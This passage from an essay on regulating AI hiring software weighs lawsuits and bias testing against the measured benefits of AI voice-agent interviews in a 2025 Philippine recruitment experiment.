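The lawsuit may prevent harm whatever the outcome, because a company that expects to defend its software in court has a reason to test it first. Private lawsuits have also become more important since April 2025, when President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority.

Slowing hiring software also causes losses, though they are harder to count than injuries. In a 2025 experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines, a recruitment company had either a person or an AI voice agent interview each applicant, and human recruiters then decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI got 12 per cent more job offers, and more of them were still in the job a month later. A ban would have prevented those gains. But when an employer postpones a screening tool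 for six months to test it for bias, somebody still gets the job, and the main loss is the recruiters' time. Of the three uses, distrust seems most justified for hiring, even though hiring software is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe.
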